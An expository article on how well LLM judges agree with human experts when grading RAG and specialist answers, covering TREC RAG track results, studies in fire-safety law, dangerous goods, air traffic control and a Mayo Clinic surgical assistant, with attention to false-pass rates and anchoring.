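The margin is widest for experts because their time costs most, which is awkward in a safety-critical field. Suppose three engineers agree that 90 of 100 answers are right and 10 are wrong, and a judge marks all 100 as right without reading them. The judge matches the other two engineers at least as well as engineer A does on 90% of the answers, and A matches them at least as well as the judge does on 100%. A margin of 0.2 lowers the rate the judge has to beat from 100% to 80%, and 90% is significantly higher than that (t = −3.3). The same happens when the judge is compared with each of the other two engineers, so it passes the test without catching any of the errors.

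Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of their test for imbalanced labels and suggest stricter thresholds where the stakes are high. A team checking a good RAG system would need both, because most of the system's answers will be right. The team should also report the false-pass rate, since the standard test treats missed errors and false alarms alike.

*AltRA-Test*, a 2026 successor by a team that includes all three inventors of the original, handles this example better. Its software draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label and compares chance-corrected agreement before and after the swap, repeating this on resampled items. By default, the judge passes if the swap increases disagreement by significantly less than 10% of the disagreement among the people. The three engineers never disagree, so the allowance is zero and the judge that passes everything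 fails the test. The newer test also works when different people label different items, as often happens when busy specialists share the work.

Both tests show that whether a judge passes depends heavily on the task. In the original trials, at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets, but a model could pass overall and still do poorly on part of the task. On images of skin lesions, for example, all the models tested passed on features of colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. In the newer trials, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each.

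One of those datasets, a collection of small photographs, has known correct labels, so we can check whether the combinations of model and prompt that pass the newer test are also accurate. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence for the test, although naming the object in a photograph is very different from judging a maintenance answer.

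Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categories such as right and wrong, the best possible judge under their measure always gives the majority label. If most of the engineers choose the wrong label because they trained on an outdated manual, this judge chooses it too.

### When the judge and the annotator disagree

TREC's 2024 RAG track provides some evidence on whether the LLM judge or the human annotators are right when they disagree. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep et al., 2025) covers 45 submitted systems that answered 36 web search queries and cited passages for their sentences. Annotators trained by NIST, the US standards institute, and GPT-4o each labelled whether the first passage a sentence cited supported it fully, partly or not at all. This tests the faithfulness of each sentence to a single passage.

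The annotators worked from scratch on 22 queries. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it. The kappas below are calculated from the published label counts and match rates.

| | From scratch | With GPT-4o's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence–passage pairs | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label from annotator and GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Annotators' share of "no support" | 35% | 31% |
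| GPT-4o's share of "no support" | 18% | 19% |

The first column is the fairer test of the judge, because people who see a label first may drift towards it (the rubber-stamp effect). The two groups of queries may also have differed in difficulty.

GPT-4o was more lenient than the annotators. Of the pairs that annotators working from scratch called unsupported, it rated 17% as fully supported and 44% as partly supported. Taken at face value, these figures mean that it missed most of the unsupported citations.

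But the annotators weren't always right. Thakur and colleagues drew 537 disagreements between GPT-4o and the annotators at random, and another person labelled them from scratch. Where the first annotator had also worked from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the annotator 31% of the time. For the other pairs, the figures were 52% and 37%. In the remaining cases, the person chose the label that neither had chosen.

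Some of the first annotators' errors were oversights. One answer stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gave both ages, but the annotator marked the sentence as unsupported. Annotators overlooked facts in the middle or at the end of a passage. They also sometimes accepted a sentence that the passage didn't support, perhaps because they knew the topic. An engineer who knows the 12-month rule could make the same mistake when the cited page never mentions it.

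GPT-4o made other kinds of errors. It treated police and security specialists as the same, overlooked claims at the end of a sentence, and rated passages as partial support when they shared only a theme with the sentence.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative for this task, but the evidence for that is mixed. The result shows that a disagreement with one annotator shouldn't automatically count as the judge's error. However, the extra labels came from one person, who called half of the disputed pairs fully supported and so may have been more lenient than the first annotators. Even so, that person rejected GPT-4o's label almost half the time.

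The low kappas in this follow-up (0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the annotators for the from-scratch pairs) cover only disputed items, so they don't measure overall agreement. Nobody relabelled the pairs on which GPT-4o and the first annotator had agreed, so any errors the two shared were not counted.

On the from-scratch disagreements, a second model, Llama 3.1 405B, also agreed more with GPT-4o than with the human annotators, with a kappa of 0.60 between the two models. This adds little evidence that GPT-4o was right, because both models labelled about half of the disputed pairs "partial support" and may share a bias towards the middle option.

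### Good rankings from unreliable labels

Despite this much disagreement over single sentences, GPT-4o and the annotators ranked the 45 systems similarly. TREC measures the similarity with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Tau was above 0.79, so the rankings agreed on roughly nine pairs in ten. Averaging over many sentences cancels much of the noise, and leniency that is the same for every system doesn't affect the ranking.

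In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern for the completeness of answers. A nugget is a fact that a good answer should contain, and a vital nugget is one it must contain. For the bridge question, "every 12 months" and "after any flood" would be two vital nuggets. GPT-4o wrote nuggets for each query and checked which ones appeared in each answer. NIST annotators edited a draft list for 36 queries, wrote the list themselves for 20 others, and checked the answers by hand in both cases.

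For vital nuggets, tau between the fully automatic and human system scores was 0.887 where people had edited a machine-drafted list, and 0.727 where they had written the list themselves. Editing a draft may have kept people's lists close to the machine's, though the 0.727 also comes from fewer queries. When Pradeep and colleagues ranked the systems on each of the 36 queries separately, the average tau was only 0.490. They conclude that the automatic method isn't good enough for finding faults in individual answers.

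When people edited the nuggets and GPT-4o did only the checking, the average tau for single queries rose to 0.662.

The 2025 track repeated the comparison with longer questions and newer judges. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B judge whether cited passages supported the answers. It ranked the systems much as the NIST annotators did, but gave every system a higher score for the share of its sentences that were supported. The increase varied widely. One system, built on GPT-5, rose from 0.41 to 0.68 and from 28th place to 16th, while another rose only from 0.78 to 0.82. A shift as large as the GPT-5 system's could mislead a developer choosing between two versions of a system.

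The direction of a judge's bias can also change from one model to the next. In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the human annotators. It found full support in the answers for 27% of the nuggets on the human-edited lists, while the annotators found it for 36%. In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave higher scores than people did to all 20 systems that both had checked. One system received 0.50 from GPT-4.1 and 0.37 from people on the same nuggets. A team that has measured its judge's leniency therefore has to measure it again after changing the model.

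Judges and annotators agreed even less on whether a passage was relevant to a question. On a five-point scale, the best automatic entry in 2025 matched the annotators' labels for 34% of passages, with a kappa of 0.21. A group of models used together still ranked the search systems in much the same order as people did, so a good ranking is weak evidence that any particular label is right.

### The dispute over replacing assessors

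TREC calls its annotators assessors, and some search researchers oppose replacing them with LLMs. Ian Soboroff of NIST argues against doing so in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), as do Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024). Both papers are about labels for retrieved passages, but much of their reasoning also applies to judging answers.

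*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), an earlier paper that Clarke and Dietz co-wrote, gives two main objections. The first is that language models aren't people. Whether a passage is relevant ultimately depends on the person who needs the information, and a model's labels may differ systematically from that person's. With a bridge manual, for example, an LLM judge with no experience of bridge work may accept an answer that is too vague for an inspector to act on.

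The second objection is circularity, which is also the flaw in RAGalyst's dataset scores. Developers can get excellent results by building the judge model into their search system. A system that is more accurate than the judge loses marks whenever their judgments differ.

The 2023 paper also considers the defence that the labelling model may be too expensive to run inside a search system, or may have information that the system lacks. It concedes that the cost argument fails if a developer uses the model only to reorder a few top results. Dietz and other colleagues later showed this with their Umbrela experiment. The danger is greater now that running a strong model costs far less than it did in 2023.

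The organisers of the RAG track argue the opposite, citing the time human annotation takes and how few queries it can cover. NIST's annotators needed about two and a half hours per query to write nuggets by hand, so all 301 queries of 2024 would have taken about 750 hours, not counting the time to check answers. The automatic method scored every submitted system on every query, and the only expense was running the model. Human labels also contain errors, as the relabelled disagreements show, and a small sample labelled by people can miss problems that a large one scored automatically would find.

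Both sides have a point, partly because they're discussing different uses. The TREC results support using a judge to rank many systems, as long as none of them was built around the same judge. Agreement on single queries and sentences was much lower, so the results don't support letting the judge decide alone whether a particular answer is safe to show an inspector. Human error doesn't change that, but it is a reason to have a second person check disputed labels, along with some answers on which the judge and the first annotator agree.

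The nugget results suggest a practical way to divide the work between an engineer and the judge. The engineer can list the facts that a correct answer to each test question must contain, or edit a list drafted by a model, which takes less time. This only has to be done once. The judge can then check the answers from every new version of the system against the list, and the engineer can read a sample of its verdicts whenever the judge or the system changes.

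## Judging specialist answers in health, finance, fire safety and transport

An LLM judge given an engineer's list of required facts doesn't have to know anything about bridges, because it only has to look for those facts in the answer. Without a list or a reference answer, it has to rely on what it learned in training, which may be much less than a specialist knows. Some ways of collecting expert labels also make a judge look better than it is.

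### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested a judge that had no reference answers. They wrote 25 questions on dietetics and 25 on mental health, which GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5-turbo answered without retrieval. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their own field. GPT-4, acting as the judge, compared the same pairs of answers, as did ten lay people per field recruited online.

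| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and lay people | 80% | 80% |

Choosing at random would give about 50% agreement, so the judge's agreement with the experts was weak. The 64% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 25 questions, and its 95% interval runs from about 45% to 80%. Telling the judge to act as an expert changed its agreement by one question in each field.

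All the judge's figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests that Szymanski and colleagues compared it with one pooled verdict per question. If so, the judge was further behind the experts than it appears in the table, because a dietitian will usually agree with the majority of ten more often than with another individual dietitian.

Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the judge sided with lay people because developers tune language models on lay people's preferences. They report a significant difference between the two groups (p < 0.0001). But the difference is only 20 versus 16 of 25 questions in dietetics and 20 versus 15 in mental health, and neither is significant when the question is the unit of analysis. They presumably counted each person's answers separately, although all ten people in a group answered the same questions.

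The experts' written reasons are more informative than the percentages. One dietitian rejected an answer for a person with diabetes because it did not stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it gave the reader a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. According to Szymanski and colleagues, the judge often overlooked problems like these. In its explanations, it mostly repeated details from the answers and praised the answers as comprehensive.

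Experts also sometimes wanted detail, for example when it taught a client how to choose foods. But one psychologist preferred a short answer because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and too much information could cause needless worry. When the judge acted as an expert, its agreement with the psychologists about which mental health answer was clearer fell from 70% to 40%. The drop is about three comparisons out of ten, so it may be due to chance.

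GPT-4 wrote its two- or three-sentence explanation after choosing, so a missing warning doesn't prove that it overlooked the danger. The study can't show whether GPT-4 was unaware of the risks of a ketogenic diet or knew them and gave them less weight than the dietitian did.

### What a reference answer adds

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) looked at knowledge more directly by comparing a judge's grading with its ability to answer the same questions. They had people label 1,200 model responses as correct or not, and they wrote a new set of finance questions called BFF-Bench. One question in the paper's data requires comparing the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting ownership in another company.

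Judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Giving them a good human-written reference answer "dramatically" improved their agreement with the annotators, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the study. The reference answer also made the judges less likely to favour their own answers.

High overall accuracy can hide this weakness. Suppose a judge can answer 85 of 100 questions itself, and it grades 95% of those correctly but only 60% of the other 15. Its overall accuracy is still about 90%. If the 15 are the specialist questions, a team that relies on the overall figure will overestimate the judge's accuracy on them.

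Many of the resulting errors are likely to be false passes. If the judge and the answering model both learned from old documents that hanger cables need inspection every 24 months, the judge will pass that answer. With a reference answer of "every 12 months", the judge can catch the mistake by comparing two numbers. But the reference has to be correct, and one that a model writes from memory may contain the same mistake.

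Both studies are now mostly of historical interest as measurements of what models know, because newer models know far more, though with large gaps. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (Thomas, Shum and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the rules for shipping dangerous goods. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, got 95.8% on multiple-choice questions without looking anything up, compared with an estimated 83.8% for people who had just taken the training course. Yet it got only 51.5% on stowage codes, which restrict where and how a ship may carry a substance. Later models may have closed some of that gap, but a model that gets half the codes wrong can't grade answers about them from memory.

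Training a model on texts from the field doesn't necessarily help much. Thomas and colleagues also tested LLaMarine, a Llama model with extra training on maritime regulation. It scored 40.7% on open questions, compared with 39.2% for a general Llama model of the same size.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports a similar problem in procurement law. An LLM's grades for answers to the qualifying exam of Poland's National Appeal Chamber differed substantially from the examining committee's.

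### Four validations from 2026

Four studies from 2026 compared LLM judges with people on specialist material, and two of them used recent judges (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5). Their validation methods can be compared, but they don't repeat the test in *No Free Labels* because none sorted its questions by whether the judge could answer them.

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) covers answers about South Korean fire-safety law, and *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) covers an assistant that explains a university's rules on postponing exams. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026), language models act as an air traffic controller. Thomas and colleagues validated their judge of dangerous-goods answers.

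| Study | Did the system retrieve documents? | Who labelled | Could they see the judge's scores? | Agreement | Direction of the judge's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | In one of three set-ups; not stated which one the check used | Two authors, not legal specialists | Not stated | 88.3% | Too strict |
| Farinas and colleagues | Yes | Three raters | Not stated | Weighted kappa 0.144 | Too generous |
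| Ghazanfari and colleagues | No | One expert | Yes | Weighted kappa 0.60 | Too strict on average |
| Thomas and colleagues | No | Two in-house experts | Yes, they reviewed them | Experts accepted 74% and 71% of scores | Not reported |

The agreement figures measure different things, so the table doesn't rank the four judges.

### Fire-safety law with official answers

South Korea's National Fire Agency answers questions from the public on a government website. Chae and colleagues collected 876 of these questions and used the agency's replies as reference answers. GPT-4o, the judge, had to return 1 if an answer was factually correct and sufficiently complete compared with the official reply, and 0 otherwise. Two of the authors independently labelled a set of answers that GPT-4o had also written, with these results:

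| Share of all checked answers | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators say correct | 61.2% | 10.8% | 72.0% |
| Annotators say wrong | 0.9% | 27.1% | 28.0% |
| Total | 62.1% | 37.9% | 100% |

Kappa comes to about 0.74, below the 0.88 between the two annotators. The false-pass rate is 0.9 / 28.0, or about 3%, and the false-fail rate 10.8 / 72.0, or 15%. Filtering answers with this judge would cut the share of wrong ones from 28% to 1.4%.

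When GPT-4o answered the questions about this law without any documents, only 24.5% of its answers passed the same judge. One reason for the low pass rate is that South Korea split its fire-safety code in two in 2022, and models trained on older text often cite the obsolete standards. GPT-4o was still a fairly good judge when given the official reply, which fits the finding in *No Free Labels*. The reply also made the work easier for the annotators, who didn't need legal training to compare two answers.

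In one case, the judge correctly rejected an answer that allowed an electricity storage facility to share a water inlet with the sprinkler system. The technical standard requires a separate inlet.

The false fails are harder to assess. Someone asked whether vehicle ramps open to the outside air can go without fire detectors. The official reply was that they may fall under an exemption for places with outside airflow, and that the local fire station should settle the details. GPT-4o listed every exemption in the standard, including the relevant one. The judge rejected this answer, but the annotators accepted it. Chae and colleagues explain that the judge tended to penalise answers with more detail than a short official reply, much as RAGalyst's correctness judge did. But the rejection is defensible here, because an installer could read the list as permission and never call the fire station.

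Chae and colleagues give a confusing example of a false pass, an answer that the judge accepted and people rejected. The question was when to inspect a military building whose approval date is unknown. The official reply was to ask the Ministry of National Defense, while GPT-4o suggested asking the fire authorities. Yet in their commentary they defend GPT-4o's answer and criticise the judge for requiring the ministry's name, so it is unclear who made the mistake.

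The low false-pass rate is encouraging, but Chae and colleagues don't report how many answers they checked. Even if they checked one answer to each of the 876 questions, 0.9% would be only about eight answers. All the checked answers came from GPT-4o, so the judge's error rates on answers from the other four models in the comparison are unknown.

### A generous judge and a cheaper model

The student assistant had a much smaller set of documents, only ten chunks of text. Its search returned six of them for every question, and a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, wrote the answer. Three raters and GPT-5.4 scored the answers to 43 questions for correctness and groundedness (another name for faithfulness), each on a scale from 0 to 2.

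The deployed model was quantised, meaning its numbers were stored at lower precision so that it could run on cheaper hardware. Farinas and colleagues also scored a full-precision version.

| | Quantised | Full precision |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' average correctness | 1.240 | 1.434 |
| Judge's average correctness | 1.442 | 1.481 (three runs) |
| Same correctness score from judge and raters | 18 of 43 | 30 of 43 |
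| Weighted kappa, correctness | 0.144 | 0.463 |
| Weighted kappa, groundedness | 0.400 | 0.389 |

The judge scored the quantised model, the one students would use, too generously. The judge's agreement with the raters on correctness was also far below the agreement between pairs of raters, which averaged a weighted kappa of 0.60.

This would have misled a university deciding which version to run. The raters' correctness scores were 0.19 points higher with full precision, while the judge's differed by only 0.04 points. Farinas and colleagues therefore recommend checking quantised models against human raters.

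They conclude that the judge agrees more closely with people when the answers are better. This may be true, but they compared only two versions, which also differed in hosting provider and software. With 43 questions, each kappa could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction.

Another possible cause is that the judge didn't see the correct answers. Farinas and colleagues wrote one for every question, but they mention only the retrieved passages and three scored examples when describing the judge's input. Without the correct answers, the judge could have checked whether an answer matched the passages but would have had less information for deciding whether it was right. That would explain why agreement on the quantised model was better for groundedness than for correctness.

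Two other models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B, also served as judges. On the full-precision answers, the three judges agreed with one another on correctness about as well as the three raters did among themselves, but GPT-5.4's weighted kappa with the raters was only 0.463.

The annotators who labelled which chunks contained each answer did not see the search results. Farinas and colleagues don't state whether the people who rated the answers saw the judge's scores.

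### Air traffic control with the scores in view

Ghazanfari and colleagues transcribed the radio calls from a sightseeing flight over San Francisco Bay. Nine language models then replied to the pilot's calls in place of the controller. GPT-5.5 compared their replies with the real controller's and rated each from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including safety and operational correctness. An expert then rated 180 of the replies on the same criteria, in files that already showed GPT-5.5's scores.

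For overall quality, the Spearman correlation was 0.67 and the quadratically weighted kappa was 0.60. Ghazanfari and colleagues call this substantial agreement and recommend the judge for large-scale screening, but they warn that the visible scores probably inflated the agreement.

People who see a number before choosing their own tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. Suppose an expert's independent ratings would have a Pearson correlation of 0.50 with the judge's and the same spread. If the expert moves each rating a quarter of the way towards the judge's, the correlation rises to 0.69, close to the reported 0.71. Nobody knows how far the study's expert moved, so the example shows only that the published figure is compatible with much weaker independent agreement.

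Anchoring also makes a judge seem less harsh than it is. The expert's overall ratings were 0.79 points higher than the judge's on average. If anchoring had moved the expert's ratings a quarter of the way toward the judge's, the difference without anchoring would be about 1.05 points.

The TREC annotators also matched GPT-4o more often when they saw its label first. Ghazanfari and colleagues could easily have ruled out this effect by deleting the judge's columns from the files before sending them to the expert.

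The choice of replies may have affected the results too. For each model, the expert received ten replies that the judge had rated highly, five with middling ratings and five with low ratings. Including low-rated replies was sensible because the expert could check whether they deserved rejection. But selecting replies from across the scale can also raise a correlation, since the extremes are easy to tell apart.

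It also affects the apparent pattern of harshness. The expert was more lenient than the judge by 0.40 points on the replies that the judge rated highly and by 1.44 points on those it rated poorly. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that the judge is harsh on bad replies, which they call the safer bias. But part of this pattern would appear with any imperfect judge, because the replies with the lowest scores include some that the judge underrated by mistake, and a second rater cannot score them below 1. The expert was more lenient even on the highly rated replies, so the judge was probably too harsh overall, at least by this expert's standard.

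A judge that scores 0.79 points below the expert on average can still give a 5 to a reply that sends an aircraft to the wrong radio frequency. Ghazanfari and colleagues don't report how many replies the judge rated as safe and the expert as unsafe, which would reveal such cases. A second expert would also help, because with only one it is impossible to tell whether the judge was too harsh or the expert too lenient.

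### Reviewing the judge's scores for dangerous goods

Thomas and colleagues based their open-ended questions on a commercial training course for people who pack, load and ship dangerous goods. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the models' answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect. A mistake in this field can put incompatible substances next to each other on a ship, where a fire is hard to contain.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 90 answers from three strong models on five qualities, using a scale of 1 to 5 and giving written reasons. To validate the judge, two in-house experts reviewed 100 of the resulting 450 scores and rated how far they agreed with each one. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as acceptance. One expert accepted 74% of the scores and the other 71%.

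The experts saw both the judge's score and its argument for that score, so the argument could sway them in addition to any anchoring on the number. A fluent argument can persuade a reviewer to overlook a missing segregation rule that they might have noticed when reading the answer alone. Even so, the experts did not accept more than a quarter of the scores. They also agreed well with each other about which scores were acceptable (weighted kappa 0.79), so the rejections were probably not random. These results give good reason to doubt Thomas and colleagues' claim that the judge's alignment with the experts is high.

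The review also missed most of what the benchmark depends on. The experts never reviewed the three-way verdicts that produced the published results. Because the scores were split among factual accuracy, completeness, relevance, clarity and coherence, a random sample of 100 would include only about 20 for factual accuracy. The other scores are not a substitute, since a clear, coherent answer can still give the wrong stowage code.

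The experts also did not record whether a rejected score was too high or too low, so nobody can calculate a false-pass rate. The same two experts could have marked 100 answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect without seeing the judge's output. That would probably have taken them about as long, and would have produced both error rates.

### Why false passes matter more

When a judge decides which answers reach users, a false fail usually takes up a reviewer's time, because the reviewer has to check the rejected answer, find it correct and release it. A false pass goes straight to the user, and since nobody has a reason to check it again, the mistake may go unnoticed until someone acts on it.

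At the rates in the fire-safety results, a judge grading 1,000 answers would produce 108 false fails and 9 false passes. The false passes do more harm overall if acting on one wrong answer is worse than making 12 unnecessary checks (108 / 9), which would take an hour at five minutes each. A missing fire detector or a shared water inlet could easily do more harm than losing an hour of work.

Raw agreement does not reflect this difference. If the same judge had made its errors in the opposite direction, with 9 false fails and 108 false passes, its agreement would still be 88.3%. But it would have released 819 answers, 13% of them wrong, compared with 1.4% for the actual judge.

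False fails still matter because a team could abandon a good system over a score that is too low. The strict fire-safety judge put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1%, compared with the annotators' 72.0%. If nobody checks the rejected answers, a worker may get no answer and guess. Counting only false passes would also favor a judge that rejects everything.

To look for false passes, an expert has to read answers that the judge accepted, without seeing its scores. Showing that these errors are rare requires a large sample. If the expert reads 300 randomly chosen accepted answers and finds no mistakes, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of accepted answers are wrong.

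## A Mayo Clinic judge checked against physicians

Physicians at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, labelled 1,285 responses that an AI assistant had given to surgical patients. An LLM judge scored the same responses afterwards, so its verdicts couldn't influence the physicians. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely the judge and the physicians agreed.

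The assistant, AIVA, is a RAG system that answers questions about preparing for and recovering from surgery. *The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version. That version retrieved ten passages from physician-approved material, re-ranked them and gave the top three to the model that wrote the answer. The 2026 version runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It is meant to decline questions outside its scope, such as insurance questions, and send patients with warning signs to emergency care.

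### Two decisions and four labels

The judge's prompt is a decision tree. The judge first decides whether the question is in scope, meaning that it concerns care before, during or after a procedure. For a question in scope, it then decides whether the response was accurate, relevant and safe. For any other message, it decides whether AIVA properly declined or redirected the patient. The two decisions lead to four labels, which the paper names after the outcomes of a diagnostic test:

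| Label in the paper | Question | What AIVA did |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | In scope | Gave a good answer, or rightly sent the patient to emergency care |
| False negative | In scope | Gave a wrong, incomplete or missing answer, or got the emergency advice wrong |
| True negative | Out of scope | Properly declined or redirected |
| False positive | Out of scope | Engaged when it should have declined |

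These names describe AIVA's performance, not the judge's. If AIVA gives a wrong answer about a drug and the judge accepts it, the response is a "false negative" in the paper's terms and the judge has made a false pass.

The judge is given the patient's question, AIVA's response, the type of surgery and the excerpts that AIVA's search found. It also has a separate knowledge base of approved guidance and medication information, in case the search missed the right passage. If there is no relevant guidance, the judge may rely on what the model learned in training. Collaco and colleagues don't report how many verdicts relied on that training. The figure would be useful because judges tend to do worst on questions that they can't answer correctly themselves and have no reference for.

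*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) provides separate evidence that a clinical judge needs source material. Ghafouri tested six judges on 416 faulty records, created by inserting known errors into the step-by-step records of AI agents working on clinical tasks. Access to clinical evidence made the judges significantly more reliable. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records as faulty. The Mayo team did not test its judge without the evidence, so it is unclear how much the evidence helped that judge.

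### From 132 invented questions to 112 patients

Two physicians developed the judge's prompt using 132 questions they wrote in the style of patients. They included ordinary questions, out-of-scope messages and difficult borderline cases, and decided the correct label for each without the judge. The team then ran the judge on AIVA's responses, read the cases where it disagreed with the physicians, and revised the prompt. The final version has worked examples and tie-breaking rules for subjects such as wound drains, medication and emergency symptoms.

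The team froze this prompt and applied it to 1,285 interactions that 112 patients at Mayo sites in Minnesota and Florida had with AIVA between March and August 2026. Two physicians from a pool of three labelled each interaction without seeing each other's labels. They discussed any disagreement and brought in the third physician if necessary.

Real patient questions are a harder test than held-out invented ones because patients send vague or misspelt messages. Invented questions are still useful for development because a team can include emergencies that rarely occur in practice. Collaco and colleagues don't report the judge's agreement on the 132 real questions, so readers can't tell whether it was lower than on the invented ones.

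AIVA did much worse with real patients than in simulated tests. In the 2025 evaluation, physicians judged 98.4% of its responses to 250 simulated questions correct, and it declined all 120 out-of-scope queries in a larger set. With real patients in 2026, the physicians accepted 72.2% of its responses, and it properly handled only 44 of 77 out-of-scope messages. The underlying model and the range of subjects had also changed, and the out-of-scope messages now included thanks and small talk, so the switch to real patients isn't the only possible reason for the drop.

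The lower accuracy made the study a better test of the judge because it produced 357 faulty responses, enough to measure the false-pass rate to within about three percentage points.

### Where the judge and the physicians differed

The judge gave the same label as the physicians to 1,196 of the 1,285 interactions, or 93.1%. Kappa was 0.852, with a 95% interval from 0.823 to 0.882. The table has the physicians' labels in the rows and the judge's in the columns:

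| Physicians' label | Good answer | Faulty answer | Properly declined | Should have declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 832 | 50 | 2 | 0 | 884 |
| Faulty answer | 23 | 294 | 7 | 0 | 324 |
| Properly declined | 2 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 44 |
| Should have declined | 5 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 33 |
| Total | 862 | 344 | 51 | 28 | 1,285 |

The physicians' agreement with each other before they settled their differences would help put the 0.852 in context, but the paper reports it only in a supplement. The agreement figure from the 2025 evaluation can't replace it. Almost every response in that evaluation was correct, so the three physicians' kappa was only 0.609 even though they agreed unanimously on 245 of 250 responses.

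Collaco and colleagues also merged the four labels into two, counting good answers and proper refusals as correct:

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians say correct | 878 | 50 | 928 |
| Physicians say faulty | 35 | 322 | 357 |
| Total | 913 | 372 | 1,285 |

The false-pass rate is 35 / 357, or 9.8%, and the false-fail rate is 50 / 928, or 5.4%. If physicians had read only the 372 responses the judge rejected, they would have read 71% fewer responses and still found 322 of the 357 faulty ones. They would have missed the other 35, about one in 26 of the 913 responses that passed.

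The judge was nearly twice as likely to be wrong about a faulty response as about a correct one. The paper reports no significant asymmetry between the two kinds of error (p = 0.11 on McNemar's test) and concludes that the judge didn't lean systematically either way. But the test compares the error counts, 50 and 35, without adjusting for the 2.6-to-1 ratio of correct to faulty responses.

The judge estimated AIVA's overall accuracy at 71.1%, close to the physicians' 72.2%. Its false fails and false passes mostly cancelled out, leaving a difference of 15 responses. A far worse judge, with 350 false fails and 335 false passes, would also have estimated 71.1%. The match therefore supports using the judge to track AIVA's average accuracy, but the judge's error rates are a better guide to its reliability on single responses.

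The judge's errors cancelled out less well for out-of-scope messages. According to the physicians, AIVA handled 57.1% of these properly; according to the judge, it handled 64.6% properly. The difference comes entirely from the judge's first decision, which was whether a message was in scope. The judge and the physicians disagreed about this on 16 messages, but on the 70 that both considered out of scope, they always agreed about whether AIVA had responded properly.

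In seven of those 16, the physicians considered the question in scope and badly answered, but the judge recorded a proper refusal. AIVA had presumably turned away patients with legitimate questions about their surgery. Clearer scope rules might prevent the judge's errors here without changing how it assesses medical content.

### What the 50 rejected answers had in common

All 50 false fails were answers to in-scope questions that the physicians had accepted. The team read each one along with the judge's reasons and recorded the main cause of the disagreement:

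| Judge's main objection | Answers |
|---|---|
| Incomplete, or not specific enough | 25 |
| Generic or overcautious emergency advice | 10 |
| Evidence didn't fit the patient or procedure | 7 |
| Unclear or conflicting timing for recovery | 5 |
| Missing safety warning or advice on when to seek help | 3 |

Suppose a patient asks how many days after the operation she can lift her toddler, and AIVA replies that she should avoid heavy lifting while she recovers. A physician might accept this as safe and relevant, but the judge would fault it for not giving the number of days.

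Collaco and colleagues describe the judge as stricter than the physicians. It may also have followed the written rules more literally, which count incomplete answers and unnecessary emergency referrals as faulty. These two objections account for 35 of the 50 disputed answers. Unlike in the TREC study of cited passages, nobody relabelled the disputed answers without seeing the earlier verdicts, so some of the 50 may be the physicians' oversights.

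The review covered only cases where the judge was too strict. A similar breakdown of the 35 false passes would have been more useful for patient safety, because it could show whether the judge tends to miss errors such as wrong doses or only small omissions.

### One model as author and judge

AIVA and the judge both run on Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the model misinterprets the guidance on stopping a blood thinner before surgery when it writes an answer, it could well make the same mistake when it judges that answer. The two systems also share some evidence. If the search returns instructions for a different operation, both receive the wrong page, and the judge can catch the mistake only if it detects the mismatch or finds the right page in its own knowledge base.

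The problem is common in medicine. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, found that only two of 49 studies tested whether a judge favoured responses from its own model or family. They recommend using a judge from a different model family and, where errors could affect patients, a panel of judges from several families.

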